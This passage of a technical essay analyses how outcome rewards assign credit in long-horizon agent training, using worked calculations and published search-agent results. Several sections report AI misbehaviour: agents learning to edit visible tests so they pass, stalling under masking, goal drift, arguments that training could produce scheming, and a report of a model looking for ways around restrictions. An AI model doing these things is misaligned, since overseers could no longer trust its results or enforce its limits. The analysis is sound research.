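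The one-bit limit has a short proof for policy gradients. Each episode's update is the advantage multiplied by the score, which depends on the agent's actions. The agent chose those actions before the reward arrived, so given the training history, the score contains no information about which behaviour the reward favours. That information can only enter through the advantage, which is a single number. If the advantage can take B different values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward.

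The proof covers only information about the reward. A coding agent's episode also contains thousands of tokens of error messages and file contents, and an agent trained to predict them could learn much more. Thinking Machines Lab also makes this point, and says the limit may hold only for policy gradients.

Keeping only the attempts that passed and training the model on every token in them doesn't get around the limit, according to *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that reworks the bit-counting argument. The model wrote the text itself, so the only new information is which attempts passed.

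### The right target, but only for the whole task

Ord's remark about the value of information leads to a stronger reply. The outcome supplies few bits, but all of them concern success, while most of the many bits from pretraining concern wording and facts that have nothing to do with repairing a program. A model that can already program may need only a small change to do it reliably, and a few bits about success could be enough to produce that change.

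GRPO's large gain on ALFWorld fits this. It came from 150 updates of 128 episodes each, or 19,200 pass-or-fail results, which hold at most 2.4 kilobytes of information.

But the reply shows only that the pass-or-fail bit is relevant to the task as a whole, not that it is relevant to any particular step. For the decision at step 37 of a 100-step task, most of the bit is noise from the other 99 steps. A simple calculation shows that whether this matters depends on what the agent needs to learn.

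### An illustration with 100 chances to slip

Imagine an agent that takes 100 steps and passes only if it makes no slip. At every step it slips with the same small probability q, independently of the others, and it plays all 100 steps even after a slip. This is an illustration and not a model of any real agent. The pass rate is

P = (1 − q)¹⁰⁰

so an agent that passes half the time slips at about 0.69% of its steps.

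How well do the outcomes reveal q? *Fisher information* measures this. If one episode contains information I about q, the best estimate from n episodes has a standard error of about 1 / √(n × I). For a pass-or-fail result,

I = (dP/dq)² / (P × (1 − P))

The derivative dP/dq is −100 × P / (1 − q), which gives

I from the outcome = 100² × P / ((1 − q)² × (1 − P))

Now suppose somebody also labels every step as a slip or not. An episode then contains 100 separate observations of q, and

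I from step labels = 100 / (q × (1 − q))

Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the information that survives when the learner sees only the outcome:

share = 100 × q / (1 − q) × P / (1 − P)

When half of all 100-step episodes pass, the outcome carries about 70% of the Fisher information that labels on every step would give about the slip rate, the chance that any one step goes wrong. After 100 episodes, outcomes alone give an estimate of 0.69%, give or take 0.10 percentage points. Labelling every step reduces the uncertainty only to 0.08 points, which is hardly worth the work. Measured in bits, the outcome's share is just 17%, because the 100 labels in an episode carry about 6 bits and the outcome carries 1. Counting bits therefore badly understates how useful outcomes are for estimating a rate that all the steps share.

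At a 1% pass rate, the share falls to about 5%. An agent with that pass rate typically slips four or five times per attempt, and a failed attempt earns the same reward whether it contains one slip or nine.

If step 37 has its own slip rate, which happens to equal the others, the factor of 100 in the formula disappears. At a 50% pass rate, the outcome then gives only 0.7% of the information that a label on step 37 would, because changing the slip rate at one step barely affects the pass rate. Raising the shared slip rate by 0.1 percentage points lowers the pass rate by about 5 points, while raising only step 37's rate by that much lowers it by 0.05 points.

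### The same example with a policy gradient

Fisher information describes the best possible estimate for someone who sees only passes and fails. A policy gradient also uses the actions the agent took, though it doesn't know which of them were slips. Let one weight, the logit log(q / (1 − q)), control the slip rate at every step. The score of a step is then 1 − q for a slip and −q otherwise. With the average reward P as the baseline, one episode contributes

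(R − P) × (number of slips − 100 × q)

The average of this is −100 × q × P, which pushes the slip rate down. At a 50% pass rate, the average's magnitude is 0.345 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so one episode has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5. If step 37 has its own weight, the ratio for that weight is only about 0.08, so the agent needs roughly 330 times as many episodes to learn about step 37 as reliably as it learns about the shared rate.

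At a 50% pass rate, every episode pushes the shared rate in the right direction. A passing episode has fewer slips than the average of 0.69 and gets a positive advantage, while a failing one has more and gets a negative advantage. For step 37, half of the episodes pass and push slightly in the right direction, but nearly half fail because of other steps and push just as slightly in the wrong direction. Only about one episode in 145 contains a slip at step 37 and pushes strongly against it.

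| Pass rate | Share of label information, shared rate | Share, step 37 alone | Signal-to-noise ratio, shared rate | Signal-to-noise ratio, step 37 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.95% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.70% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.26% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

At a 1% pass rate, the policy gradient learns a habit shared by all 100 steps only slightly faster than it learns a single decision. In both cases, it learns mostly from passes, which occur about once in 100 episodes and show that all 100 steps were right. Outcome rewards teach the habit much faster than the single decision only when the agent already passes a fair share of its attempts. In a real network, the single decision would be learned more slowly than the table suggests, because the other 99 steps would add noise to the same weights.

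A *habit* here is a tendency that operates at many steps, such as carrying on after an error. An agent can learn a habit from a pass or fail far more easily than it can learn how to make one rare decision.

How often the agent makes the mistake also matters. Suppose it must choose between two modules at the start and picks the wrong one half the time. It always fails after the wrong choice and succeeds half the time after the right one. The outcome then gives about a third as much information as a label on this choice would, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.7. So a single decision that often ruins the attempt is not hard to learn, provided the same decision comes up again in training.

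Making an episode longer does little harm to habit learning if the pass rate stays the same. At a pass rate of 50%, the share is about 70% whether the episode has 100 steps or 1,000. But an agent that keeps its slip rate of 0.69% per step would pass a 1,000-step task only 0.1% of the time, and the share would fall to 0.7%. Developers who lengthen tasks therefore need another way to keep the pass rate up.

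Quitting early fits the example even better than slipping does. Quitting ends the episode, so an attempt contains at most one such mistake, and a fail is strong evidence that the agent quit. At a 50% pass rate, the outcome gives 96% of the information that step labels would, and the signal-to-noise ratio of one episode is about 5. At a 1% pass rate, the outcome gives only 22% of that information.

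### Does the network treat it as one habit?

The calculation assumes that a single weight controls the slip rate at every step. A network might instead learn to carry on after a failed test without learning to carry on after a missing file. If a tendency applies to only 10 of the 100 steps, the share of information at a 50% pass rate is 7%, about ten times the share for a single decision and a tenth of the share for a habit that applies at every step.

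If the network carries a habit from one task to another, every attempt in a batch of 128 different tasks helps train that habit, but only the attempts at a particular program help train a decision about that program's parser.

The 13-parameter result suggests that, at least in mathematics, one small change can improve behaviour on many problems at once. Thinking Machines Lab found that its models learned to backtrack and check their work when the reward depended only on the final answer, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA. Those are habits in the sense used here, although the problems involved no tools and the attempts were at most 8,192 tokens long.

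Related theory covers a learner that sees every step of a correct solution. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines whether long solutions need more training examples when one shared rule produces every step. In one earlier result it lists, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the solution's length. In another, the number has no explicit dependence on length but includes a larger factor for the complexity of the rule. Sharing a rule can therefore limit how many more examples long solutions need, but these results don't cover a learner that sees only a pass or fail.

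### Other causes of failure, and other habits

In the example, the agent fails only because of slips. If the task is also hard, so that an agent that never slips still passes only 30% of the time, the overall pass rate drops from 50% to 15% at the same slip rate. The signal-to-noise ratio for the shared rate drops from 1.5 to 0.44, while the ratio for step 37 stays at about 0.08, because failures unrelated to that step already caused most of its noise. The habit is still much easier to learn, but step 37 now takes about 30 times as many episodes as the habit, down from about 330 times.

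Outcomes alone also can't separate the two causes. An agent that avoids slips in 50% of its attempts and passes 30% of those has the same pass rate as one that avoids slips in 30% and passes 50% of those. The policy gradient can separate the causes' effects on average, because the agent's random choices work like an experiment. But if the same weights control both persistence and, for example, the length of progress summaries, training one will change the other.

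Outcome rewards reinforce unwanted habits in the same way if those habits actually raise the pass rate. If a coding agent can see the tests and edit them so that they always pass, it may be able to do so in every task, and outcome rewards would teach it to edit tests as efficiently as they teach persistence.

### Is it always better to continue?

An agent that has finished a repair has to decide whether to keep editing. Suppose another round of edits turns 30% of bad repairs into good ones but breaks 5% of good ones. If the repair has a 50% chance of being good, the extra round raises the chance of passing to 62.5%. If it has a 90% chance, the extra round lowers it to 88.5%. The agent therefore needs to learn to continue only when the repair is likely enough to be bad, which is closer to a judgement than to a habit.

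A pass or fail also doesn't discourage pointless work. When the repair has become impossible, the agent fails whether it stops at once or tries for another 60 steps, so both choices have an advantage of zero. If outcome rewards have taught the agent elsewhere that continuing helps it pass, it will probably continue here too. To teach it to stop and report the problem, developers would need to penalize each step or include tasks where reporting the problem counts as a pass.

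So outcomes may well be good at teaching an agent not to give up while being poor at teaching it when to give up.

### Outcome and step supervision in theory

Two theoretical papers examine how much step-by-step feedback would help in general, without assuming PPO or GRPO. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) starts with a fixed set of recorded episodes. The learner sees only each episode's total reward, which is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps.

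Their method picks, from a set of candidate reward functions, the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any standard algorithm that needs them. Up to a constant factor, the error in the predicted total reward of a new policy is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of recorded episodes. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures *coverage*, the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that recorded the data.

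This could fail if errors cancelled out. A candidate might give one step 0.5 too much and a later step 0.5 too little, and still get every total right. Jia and colleagues rule this out by considering episodes that pass through the same situation. If agents reach it by two routes and leave it by two routes, the data contain all four combinations. Comparing their totals shows how much the two routes in differ and how much the two routes out differ, so a candidate with the wrong difference would get some of the totals wrong.

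According to one theoretical analysis, outcome supervision is no harder than step supervision, apart from polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. For a fixed error, the number of episodes in the bound grows with the cube of H, so a task ten times as long may need a thousand times the data. The bound is an upper limit, so the real requirement could be much lower.

For language-model agents, the conditions are a bigger problem than the cube.

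- Episodes have to pass through the same situations. When the situation includes the whole history, as it does for a language model, two different episodes never meet again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage then has to hold for whole episodes. If a new policy is 5% more likely to take each of 100 particular actions, it is about 130 times as likely to produce the whole sequence.
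- The true reward function has to be among the candidates.
- The data have to be fixed in advance. PPO and GRPO collect new episodes as the agent changes.

The theorem also uses "step supervision" to mean revealing the true reward at each step. For a coding agent graded by hidden tests, that reward is zero at every step before the last, so revealing it adds nothing, and step supervision is by definition the same as outcome supervision. The theorem therefore doesn't show that labeling a particular edit as a mistake would be of little use.

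A second result from the same paper is closer to such labels. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of *any* policy can serve as the reward for each step without changing which policy is best. Using Q, the expected final reward after an action, can make a different policy best. Suppose an agent first chooses between two approaches. Its current policy picks each half the time. It passes 60% of the time with the first but only 20% with the second, because it usually carries out the second badly. If it carried out the second well, it would pass 90% of the time.

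| | First approach | Second approach, carried out well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Q at each step | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.10 |
| Advantage at each step | 0.20 + 0 = 0.20 | −0.20 + 0.70 = 0.50 |

Rewarding Q favours the first approach because it counts a promising position twice. Rewarding advantages favours the approach that passes more often, because an approach's advantages add up to its chance of passing minus 0.40, the current policy's average. This supports methods such as VinePPO that estimate advantages by restarting from intermediate steps, but they are less certain to favour the right approach as their estimates become less accurate.

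*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data. Its algorithm also needs a number of episodes that grows with the cube of the episode length, H, under a similar coverage condition and some further assumptions about the value functions it can represent. That is only about H times as many episodes as a comparable method needs with step rewards.

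The algorithm has little in common with GRPO. It finds the most optimistic combination of value function and reward function that still fits the data, then tests it by following the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, for every h. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this optimization is computationally inefficient, but they give a simpler version for environments whose responses are fully predictable. So both papers show what a sufficiently good algorithm could learn from outcomes, which can be a lot more than a policy gradient learns from them.

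Outcome rewards aren't always enough, either. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. An agent that receives a reward after each step can learn the task in a number of episodes that grows with d², but any algorithm that receives only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with d. The total-reward version is as hard as a known problem in which nearly every choice earns the same reward until the learner is close to the right one. This is much the same difficulty an agent faces when all its attempts fail, and episode length can't be the cause in a task with only two steps.

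For policy gradients, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that a model trained with step rewards can start out much weaker. It has to be accurate at predicting the next token, but doesn't need a reasonable chance of getting the whole sequence right. In the example with slips, an agent that gets 95.5% of its steps right passes a 100-step task 1% of the time. Step rewards would give it useful feedback in every episode, while outcome rewards would do so only when it passes.

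## Persistence in agents trained on final outcomes

If outcome rewards teach an agent not to give up, the change should be visible during training. The easiest measure is the number of steps the agent takes before it stops. Several teams that train search agents have published these counts, which rose steeply in some runs and fell in others.

### ASearcher's long searches

Persistence rose most steeply in a search agent called ASearcher. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier open agents searched shallowly partly because training limited them to ten turns or fewer, so they raised the limit to 128. They trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with GRPO. The only reward came at the end, when another language model judged whether the answer was right.

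The number of tool calls climbed to around 40 after 200 updates, and some attempts reached 70. (The figure in the abstract is more than 100.) The agent's score rose from 43.7% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 28.7% to 51.1% on xBench-DeepSearch, another set of hard search questions.

The extra searching seems to have been useful. The trained agent's accuracy rose as Gao and colleagues raised the minimum number of turns it had to take.

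The choice of tasks also encouraged long searches. For the second stage of training, the developers kept only questions that took at least five tool calls to solve. An agent that gives up after three calls will fail nearly all of these. Training therefore selected for persistence because the developers chose tasks that reward it.

A high turn limit does much less by itself. Gao and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters under a limit of 32 turns, and the models' searches rose to only about six per attempt. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports a similar result for an 8-billion-parameter model. With 32 turns allowed, agents averaged about eight searches when trained with two of the four methods and four when trained with the other two. Agents trained with three of the methods scored about 5% higher with a limit of four turns than with 32.

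### Agents that learned to search less

*MTA-Agent* (2026) reports a smaller rise in turns for an agent that answers questions about images. Before reinforcement learning, the agent took 2.27 turns on average, and 62% of its attempts ended after one or two. Afterwards, 32% of attempts ran to the limit of six turns, 24% took three and 21% took four, so the average must have been at least 3.7. Because so many attempts hit the limit, we can't tell how many turns the agent would have taken without it.

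*WebSeer* (2025) is more informative because it separates the stages of training. The original model usually made about three tool calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several pages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example transcripts, raised the most common number to ten, and some attempts ran to 50. Reinforcement learning then narrowed the range to five to eight calls, and both very short and very long attempts became rare.

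*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) also starts with supervised fine-tuning, training a medical search agent on the shortest successful transcript for each task. It then uses GRPO with a reward that depends on the final answer: 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for an incorrect answer. The paper tests the agent on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, and on its Chinese counterpart, with up to 128 tool calls per question. Accuracy rose by about two points on each, while the agent made fewer calls.

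| Agent | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MTA-Agent* | Most common number of turns | 1 | 6 (the limit) |
| *WebSeer* | Most common number of calls | 10 | 5 to 8 |
| *QuarkMedSearch*, English | Calls per correct answer | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| *QuarkMedSearch*, English | Attempts finished within the limits | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| *QuarkMedSearch*, Chinese | Calls per correct answer | 28.1 | 24.0 |
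| *QuarkMedSearch*, Chinese | Attempts finished within the limits | 67.6% | 72.5% |

ASearcher and *QuarkMedSearch* are the most relevant here because their reward depended on the final answer. The other two are better treated as evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

Whether training lengthens or shortens an agent's searches seems to depend on where the agent starts. Agents that stopped too early learned to search longer, while agents that had already picked up long searches from transcripts learned to trim them. You'd expect this if training moves an agent towards the amount of searching that earns reward, but not if it simply teaches agents to keep going. Even if the average number of calls improves, the agent may still stop too early or too late on a particular question.

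The final agent in *WebSeer* makes roughly twice as many calls as the original model, but the increase came from another stage of training, and reinforcement learning then reduced the number. Comparing only the original model with the final agent could therefore lead one to credit the increase to reinforcement learning.

*ModalSearcher* (2026) comes closest to measuring recovery from failure. When its agent couldn't find an important clue, it often repeated the same search, or nearly the same one, until it ran out of turns. Its developers tracked repeated searches and attempts that hit the turn limit over 110 updates of one training run, and concluded that reinforcement learning reduced both. Attempts also got shorter because the agent wasted fewer steps.

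*QuarkMedSearch* gives an example of good recovery. After five failed searches in a row, the agent tried the names of specific proteins, then switched to a broader description and found the study it needed. But one transcript from a trained agent can't show what the untrained agent would have done, and none of the counts above compare an agent before and after training from the same half-finished state.

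### Failing at greater length

The training formula can also make attempts longer. Gao and colleagues used a version of GRPO that, like DeepSeekMath's, divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in the attempt.

If two of eight attempts in a group pass, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. One failed attempt might stop after 10 steps and 5,000 tokens, while another continues for 100 steps and 50,000 tokens.

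- Each token of the short failure gets −0.58 / 5,000 = −0.000116.
- Each token of the long failure gets −0.58 / 50,000 = −0.0000116.

The division leaves each failed attempt with the same total of −0.58 across its tokens, but an attempt ten times as long is penalized a tenth as much per token.

The harm appears at step 10, where one attempt stopped and the other continued. Suppose the situation was already hopeless, and the agent stops there half the time. Both choices lead to failure, so the pushes against stopping and against continuing should cancel on average, and without the division they do. The division makes the push against stopping ten times as strong as the push against continuing, so the agent becomes less likely to stop even though continuing gained it nothing.

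For passing attempts the bias runs the other way, because each token of a short pass gets more reinforcement than each token of a long one. Now suppose half the group passes, so a pass counts as +1 and a fail as −1. After 10 steps, the agent can submit its work or take another 90 steps:

| Situation at step 10 | Chance of passing if it submits | Chance of passing if it continues | Better choice | Choice that the division favours |
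|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 0% | 0% | No difference | Continuing |
| Poor | 20% | 10% | Submitting | Continuing |
| Promising | 90% | 95% | Continuing | Submitting |

In the promising case, the average advantage is +0.8 for submitting and +0.9 for continuing. Dividing by 5,000 and 50,000 tokens respectively gives 0.00016 and 0.000018 per token, so submitting, the worse choice, gets about nine times as much reinforcement per token. An agent trained this way would tend to prolong bad attempts and skip useful checks on good ones.

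Liu and colleagues removed the division in a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO. *QuarkMedSearch* also avoids the problem by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. The attempts of the *QuarkMedSearch* agent got shorter during training while ASearcher's got longer, as the bias would predict. But the two runs differed in their starting models and tasks, so this is weak evidence. A proper test would train the same agent with and without the division and compare the lengths of its failed attempts.

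The division could well have lengthened some of ASearcher's attempts, but it doesn't explain why the agent's accuracy also rose or why forcing it to take more turns helped.

### Limits, masking, penalties and discounts

Developers must also decide how to score attempts that hit the step limit, and the simplest choice is to count them as failures. In the group above, every step of a cut-off attempt then gets −0.58, even if the agent was one step from the answer. This teaches the agent to finish in time, which could explain why more attempts finished in *QuarkMedSearch*, even if the agent's effort on difficult questions did not change.

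A reward based only on the final outcome can also teach the agent to guess just before time runs out. *QuarkMedSearch* reports a stronger version of this behavior under a different reward, which gave points for a correctly formatted answer even when the answer was wrong. To get those points, the model learned to give up and force out an answer within its context window.

*Masking* is a gentler way to treat attempts that exceed a limit. *VSearcher* (2026) allows up to 30 tool calls. Attempts that exceed this or other limits count towards the group's average but don't contribute directly to the update, presumably to avoid punishing good work that was cut short.

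Masking creates another incentive, however. A cut-off attempt in effect has an advantage of zero, while a wrong answer has −0.58. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average advantage is

p × 1.73 − (1 − p) × 0.58

which is zero at p = 0.25, the group's pass rate. When its answer is less likely than that to be right, the agent does better by running out the clock than by answering. Agents may not discover this, but longer attempts under masking could be a sign of stalling rather than effort.

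A *length penalty* subtracts a small amount from the reward for every step. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, another 60 steps subtract 0.06, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of passing by more than six percentage points. Such a penalty can teach an agent to abandon a hopeless repair, which a pass-or-fail reward alone can't. If the penalty is too large, the agent will also learn to abandon repairs that are difficult but possible.

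*Discounting* reduces the reward by a fixed fraction for each step it takes to arrive. At 0.99 per step, a pass after 200 steps is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13% of its full value, at the start of the attempt. A method that takes 50 steps but passes only a quarter of the time is worth 15%, so it ranks above a method that always passes after 200 steps. At 0.999 per step, the 200-step method would be worth 82% and the 50-step method only 24%.

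Discounting alone doesn't make quitting attractive, because quitting still earns nothing, but discounting combined with a length penalty can. With a penalty of 0.001 per step and no discount, a 200-step attempt is worth starting if it has more than a 20% chance of passing. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that threshold rises to about 65%. ASearcher's objective has no discount, so discounting didn't discourage its long attempts.

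### Distraction and goal drift

An agent that takes many steps may spend them on the wrong thing, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for cases where a temporary subgoal replaces the overall goal. For example, a coding agent might spend the rest of its attempt on a library warning, or a checking agent might keep rejecting answers that are good enough.

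Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use the term more broadly, for any departure from the agent's original goal over time. They tested language models as portfolio managers in a stock-trading simulation. The instructions might tell the agent to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and messages from stakeholders then push it towards profit, and unrelated technical questions distract it. Each stock serves only one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following. A drift score of 0 means the agent invested as faithfully as in a run without pressure, and 1 is the maximum drift.

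All four models drifted when their instructions simply stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps and then return to cutting emissions. This test resembles a measurement of the return rate, except that the detour was part of the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though it was slightly worse at selling the stocks it no longer needed. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 steps.

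To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

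If the explanation is right, some apparent persistence has little to do with the goal. An agent whose transcript contains 60 similar actions may take a 61st because of the pattern, whether or not it still helps.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and clearer instructions. All the newer models resisted the pressure for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

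In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Both would have looked very persistent if persistence were measured by counting steps.

These weaknesses depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues ran only five simulations per condition in the emergency room and ten in the trading environment, so small differences between models don't mean much.

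Neither study compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, though other studies may have. The nearest comparison is between versions of a model with and without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the reversed goal with extended reasoning, but that may be because it thought more before acting rather than because of its training. Without a before-and-after comparison, we can't attribute the newer models' resistance to drift to outcome rewards, since developers changed many other things between generations.

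### From persistence to goals

Some AI safety researchers expect this kind of training to produce more than persistent habits. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), argue that trained models may come to plan towards goals that they represent internally, and that these goals may apply over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether such a model might behave well during training in order to gain power later. Applied to agents trained on long tasks, the argument runs roughly as follows:

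1. On a long task, an agent that stops early or wanders off usually fails.
2. Training on outcomes therefore makes agents more persistent.
3. If the tasks are varied enough, planning towards a goal works better than a collection of separate habits, so training favours agents that have goals.
4. Those goals carry over to new situations and to periods longer than the training episodes.
5. An agent with such goals has a reason to avoid interruption and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal.

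Carlsmith identifies a gap in this argument. Rewards put direct pressure only on what happens within an episode. A goal about what happens afterwards would have to arise in some other way, for example as a by-product of how the model generalizes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in a June 2026 interview. He said developers currently run reinforcement learning over periods of a week at most, so he expects models to learn to seek short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals.

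One objection, based on weak credit assignment, is that a single reward at the end of a long episode is too noisy to select for anything as specific as a goal. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly find that, across the whole field, a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding step-level signals. They also list drifting from the goal and declaring a half-finished job done among the failures agents still show.

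In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 failed attempts at OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, with successful ones by hand. In 78% of the failures, they found sequences of steps identical to ones in successful attempts, and 38.56% of the steps were valid. GRPO penalizes all of these steps, just as it rewards the unreasonable steps that Ding and colleagues found in successful attempts.

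This noise is a serious problem for teaching single decisions but a much smaller one for teaching habits such as not quitting, provided the agent already passes a fair share of its attempts. The OSWorld figures describe errors in individual attempts. These errors can cancel over many episodes, so the figures don't show that agents fail to learn persistence.

The first claim in the argument follows almost directly from arithmetic. The second has moderate support from *ASearcher*, whose agent searched longer and got better answers. But *QuarkMedSearch* rewarded correct answers and its agent learned to search less, so the second claim should be limited to tasks where persistence increases the reward.

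There is much less evidence that persistent agents acquire goals. A habit of trying a different query after a failed search could produce much of ASearcher's behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter agent trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia did about as well on the live web as one trained there (65.6% against 64.5%, averaged over seven sets of questions). This generalization is useful, but the questions were of the same kind in both settings, so good search habits could account for it.

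The drift tests give some reason to doubt that the agents had robust goals. Many newer models kept drifting when they took over a transcript in which another model had drifted from its goal, which looks more like following a pattern than pursuing an aim. These tests concern goals given in the instructions, so they can't rule out goals acquired in training.

Weak credit assignment offers limited reassurance, because training too imprecise to produce a specific goal is also too imprecise to produce the one its developers intended. Even perfect credit assignment can't distinguish an agent that aims to repair the program from one that aims only to make the tests pass if both get the same reward. Either agent could learn to be persistent.

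None of these experiments tests whether goals outlast the episode or lead agents to resist interruption. The closest observation comes from a deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they ran into restrictions, whereas a newer one built for long-running work often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restrictions. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs until it trained them to do better.

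These observations don't show which stage of training made the model persistent. The model could also behave this way without a goal that extends beyond the task, because an agent with a strong habit of trying something else after every obstacle will eventually try something it wasn't allowed to do.

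## How long training episodes are in current runs

How much these problems matter depends on how long real training episodes are. Episodes in published work range from 15 steps in a simulated shop to attempts that last hours and process about 700,000 tokens.

### What developers have published

Some of the longest published episodes come from Alibaba. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models to build whole software projects from written specifications. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained two GLM coding agents that summarize their history when the context fills up and then continue. The table also includes Wei and colleagues' terminal agents.

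| Model | Kind of figure | Length of one episode | Tasks × attempts per update | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, 2.4T | Average | About 700,000 tokens | 32 × 16 | Graded score |
| Qwen 3.6, 122B | Average | 1.93 hours | 32 × 16 | Graded score |
| Qwen3.5-4B, terminal | Average | 26 to 30 turns | 128 to 2,048 episodes | Hidden tests |
| Qwen3.5-4B, terminal | Limit | 64 turns and 65,536 tokens | 128 to 2,048 episodes | Hidden tests |
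| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | Limit | Four contexts of 80,000 tokens | 128 × 1 | Task correctness |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30B | Limit | Four contexts of 64,000 tokens | 128 × 1 | Task correctness |

The Qwen token count seems to include text the model reads, such as files and test output. Toby Ord's figure of a million tokens per task covered only output and was an estimate, not a measurement of any training run, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

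Much academic work, including *T2SPO* (2026), still uses ALFWorld and WebShop, which limit episodes to 50 and 15 steps respectively. Other published averages are for agents that have finished training. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) reports an average of 23 reasoning steps per task for a research agent, but the average during training may differ.

A context window limits how much a model can read at once, so its size doesn't tell us how long training episodes are. Kimi advertises a window of one million tokens for its K3 model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one of the same size. An episode may use a small part of the window, or run well past it if the agent summarizes along the way.

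The table doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their publications about new models normally cover evaluations and safeguards, but not tokens per training episode, attempts per task or batch size. Their episodes could be much longer or shorter than Alibaba's. Rohin Shah has said that developers train over periods of a week at most, which gives only a very loose upper limit on episode length.

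The longest runs in the table gave partial credit instead of a bare pass or fail. A second model graded the Qwen agents' code with separately written tests, and attempts that ran out of time still got a score for the work they had finished. An agent that completes 60% of a project therefore earns more than one that gives up after 10%, even if neither finishes. This rewards persistence and makes it much less likely that every attempt in a group gets the same score.

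Within an attempt, though, Wang and colleagues assigned credit as coarsely as GRPO does. The flagship model still improved from 52.5% to 58.5% on NL2RepoBench, a test of building software repositories, in 48 updates. So a single reward per episode can train an agent even when episodes are around 700,000 tokens long, at least when the reward is a graded score. The result doesn't show whether the agent learned better individual decisions or better general habits.

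### Episode length and METR's time horizon

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. This measure of human time is easy to mistake for episode length.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives time horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR listed a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

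In the January data, horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Chen and colleagues accept the measured trend but don't treat it as a law. They point out that researchers still dispute whether tasks are comparable across generations of models and whether the results extend to messier real work.

A 16-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, so it doesn't mean that the model trained on 16-hour episodes. An agent may be much faster. If it needs 300 turns of 30 seconds each, it finishes in two and a half hours. Running time also depends on the hardware. *VSearcher* allowed the same two and a half hours for an episode of at most 30 tool calls and 30,000 tokens, because running many attempts in parallel can slow each one down.

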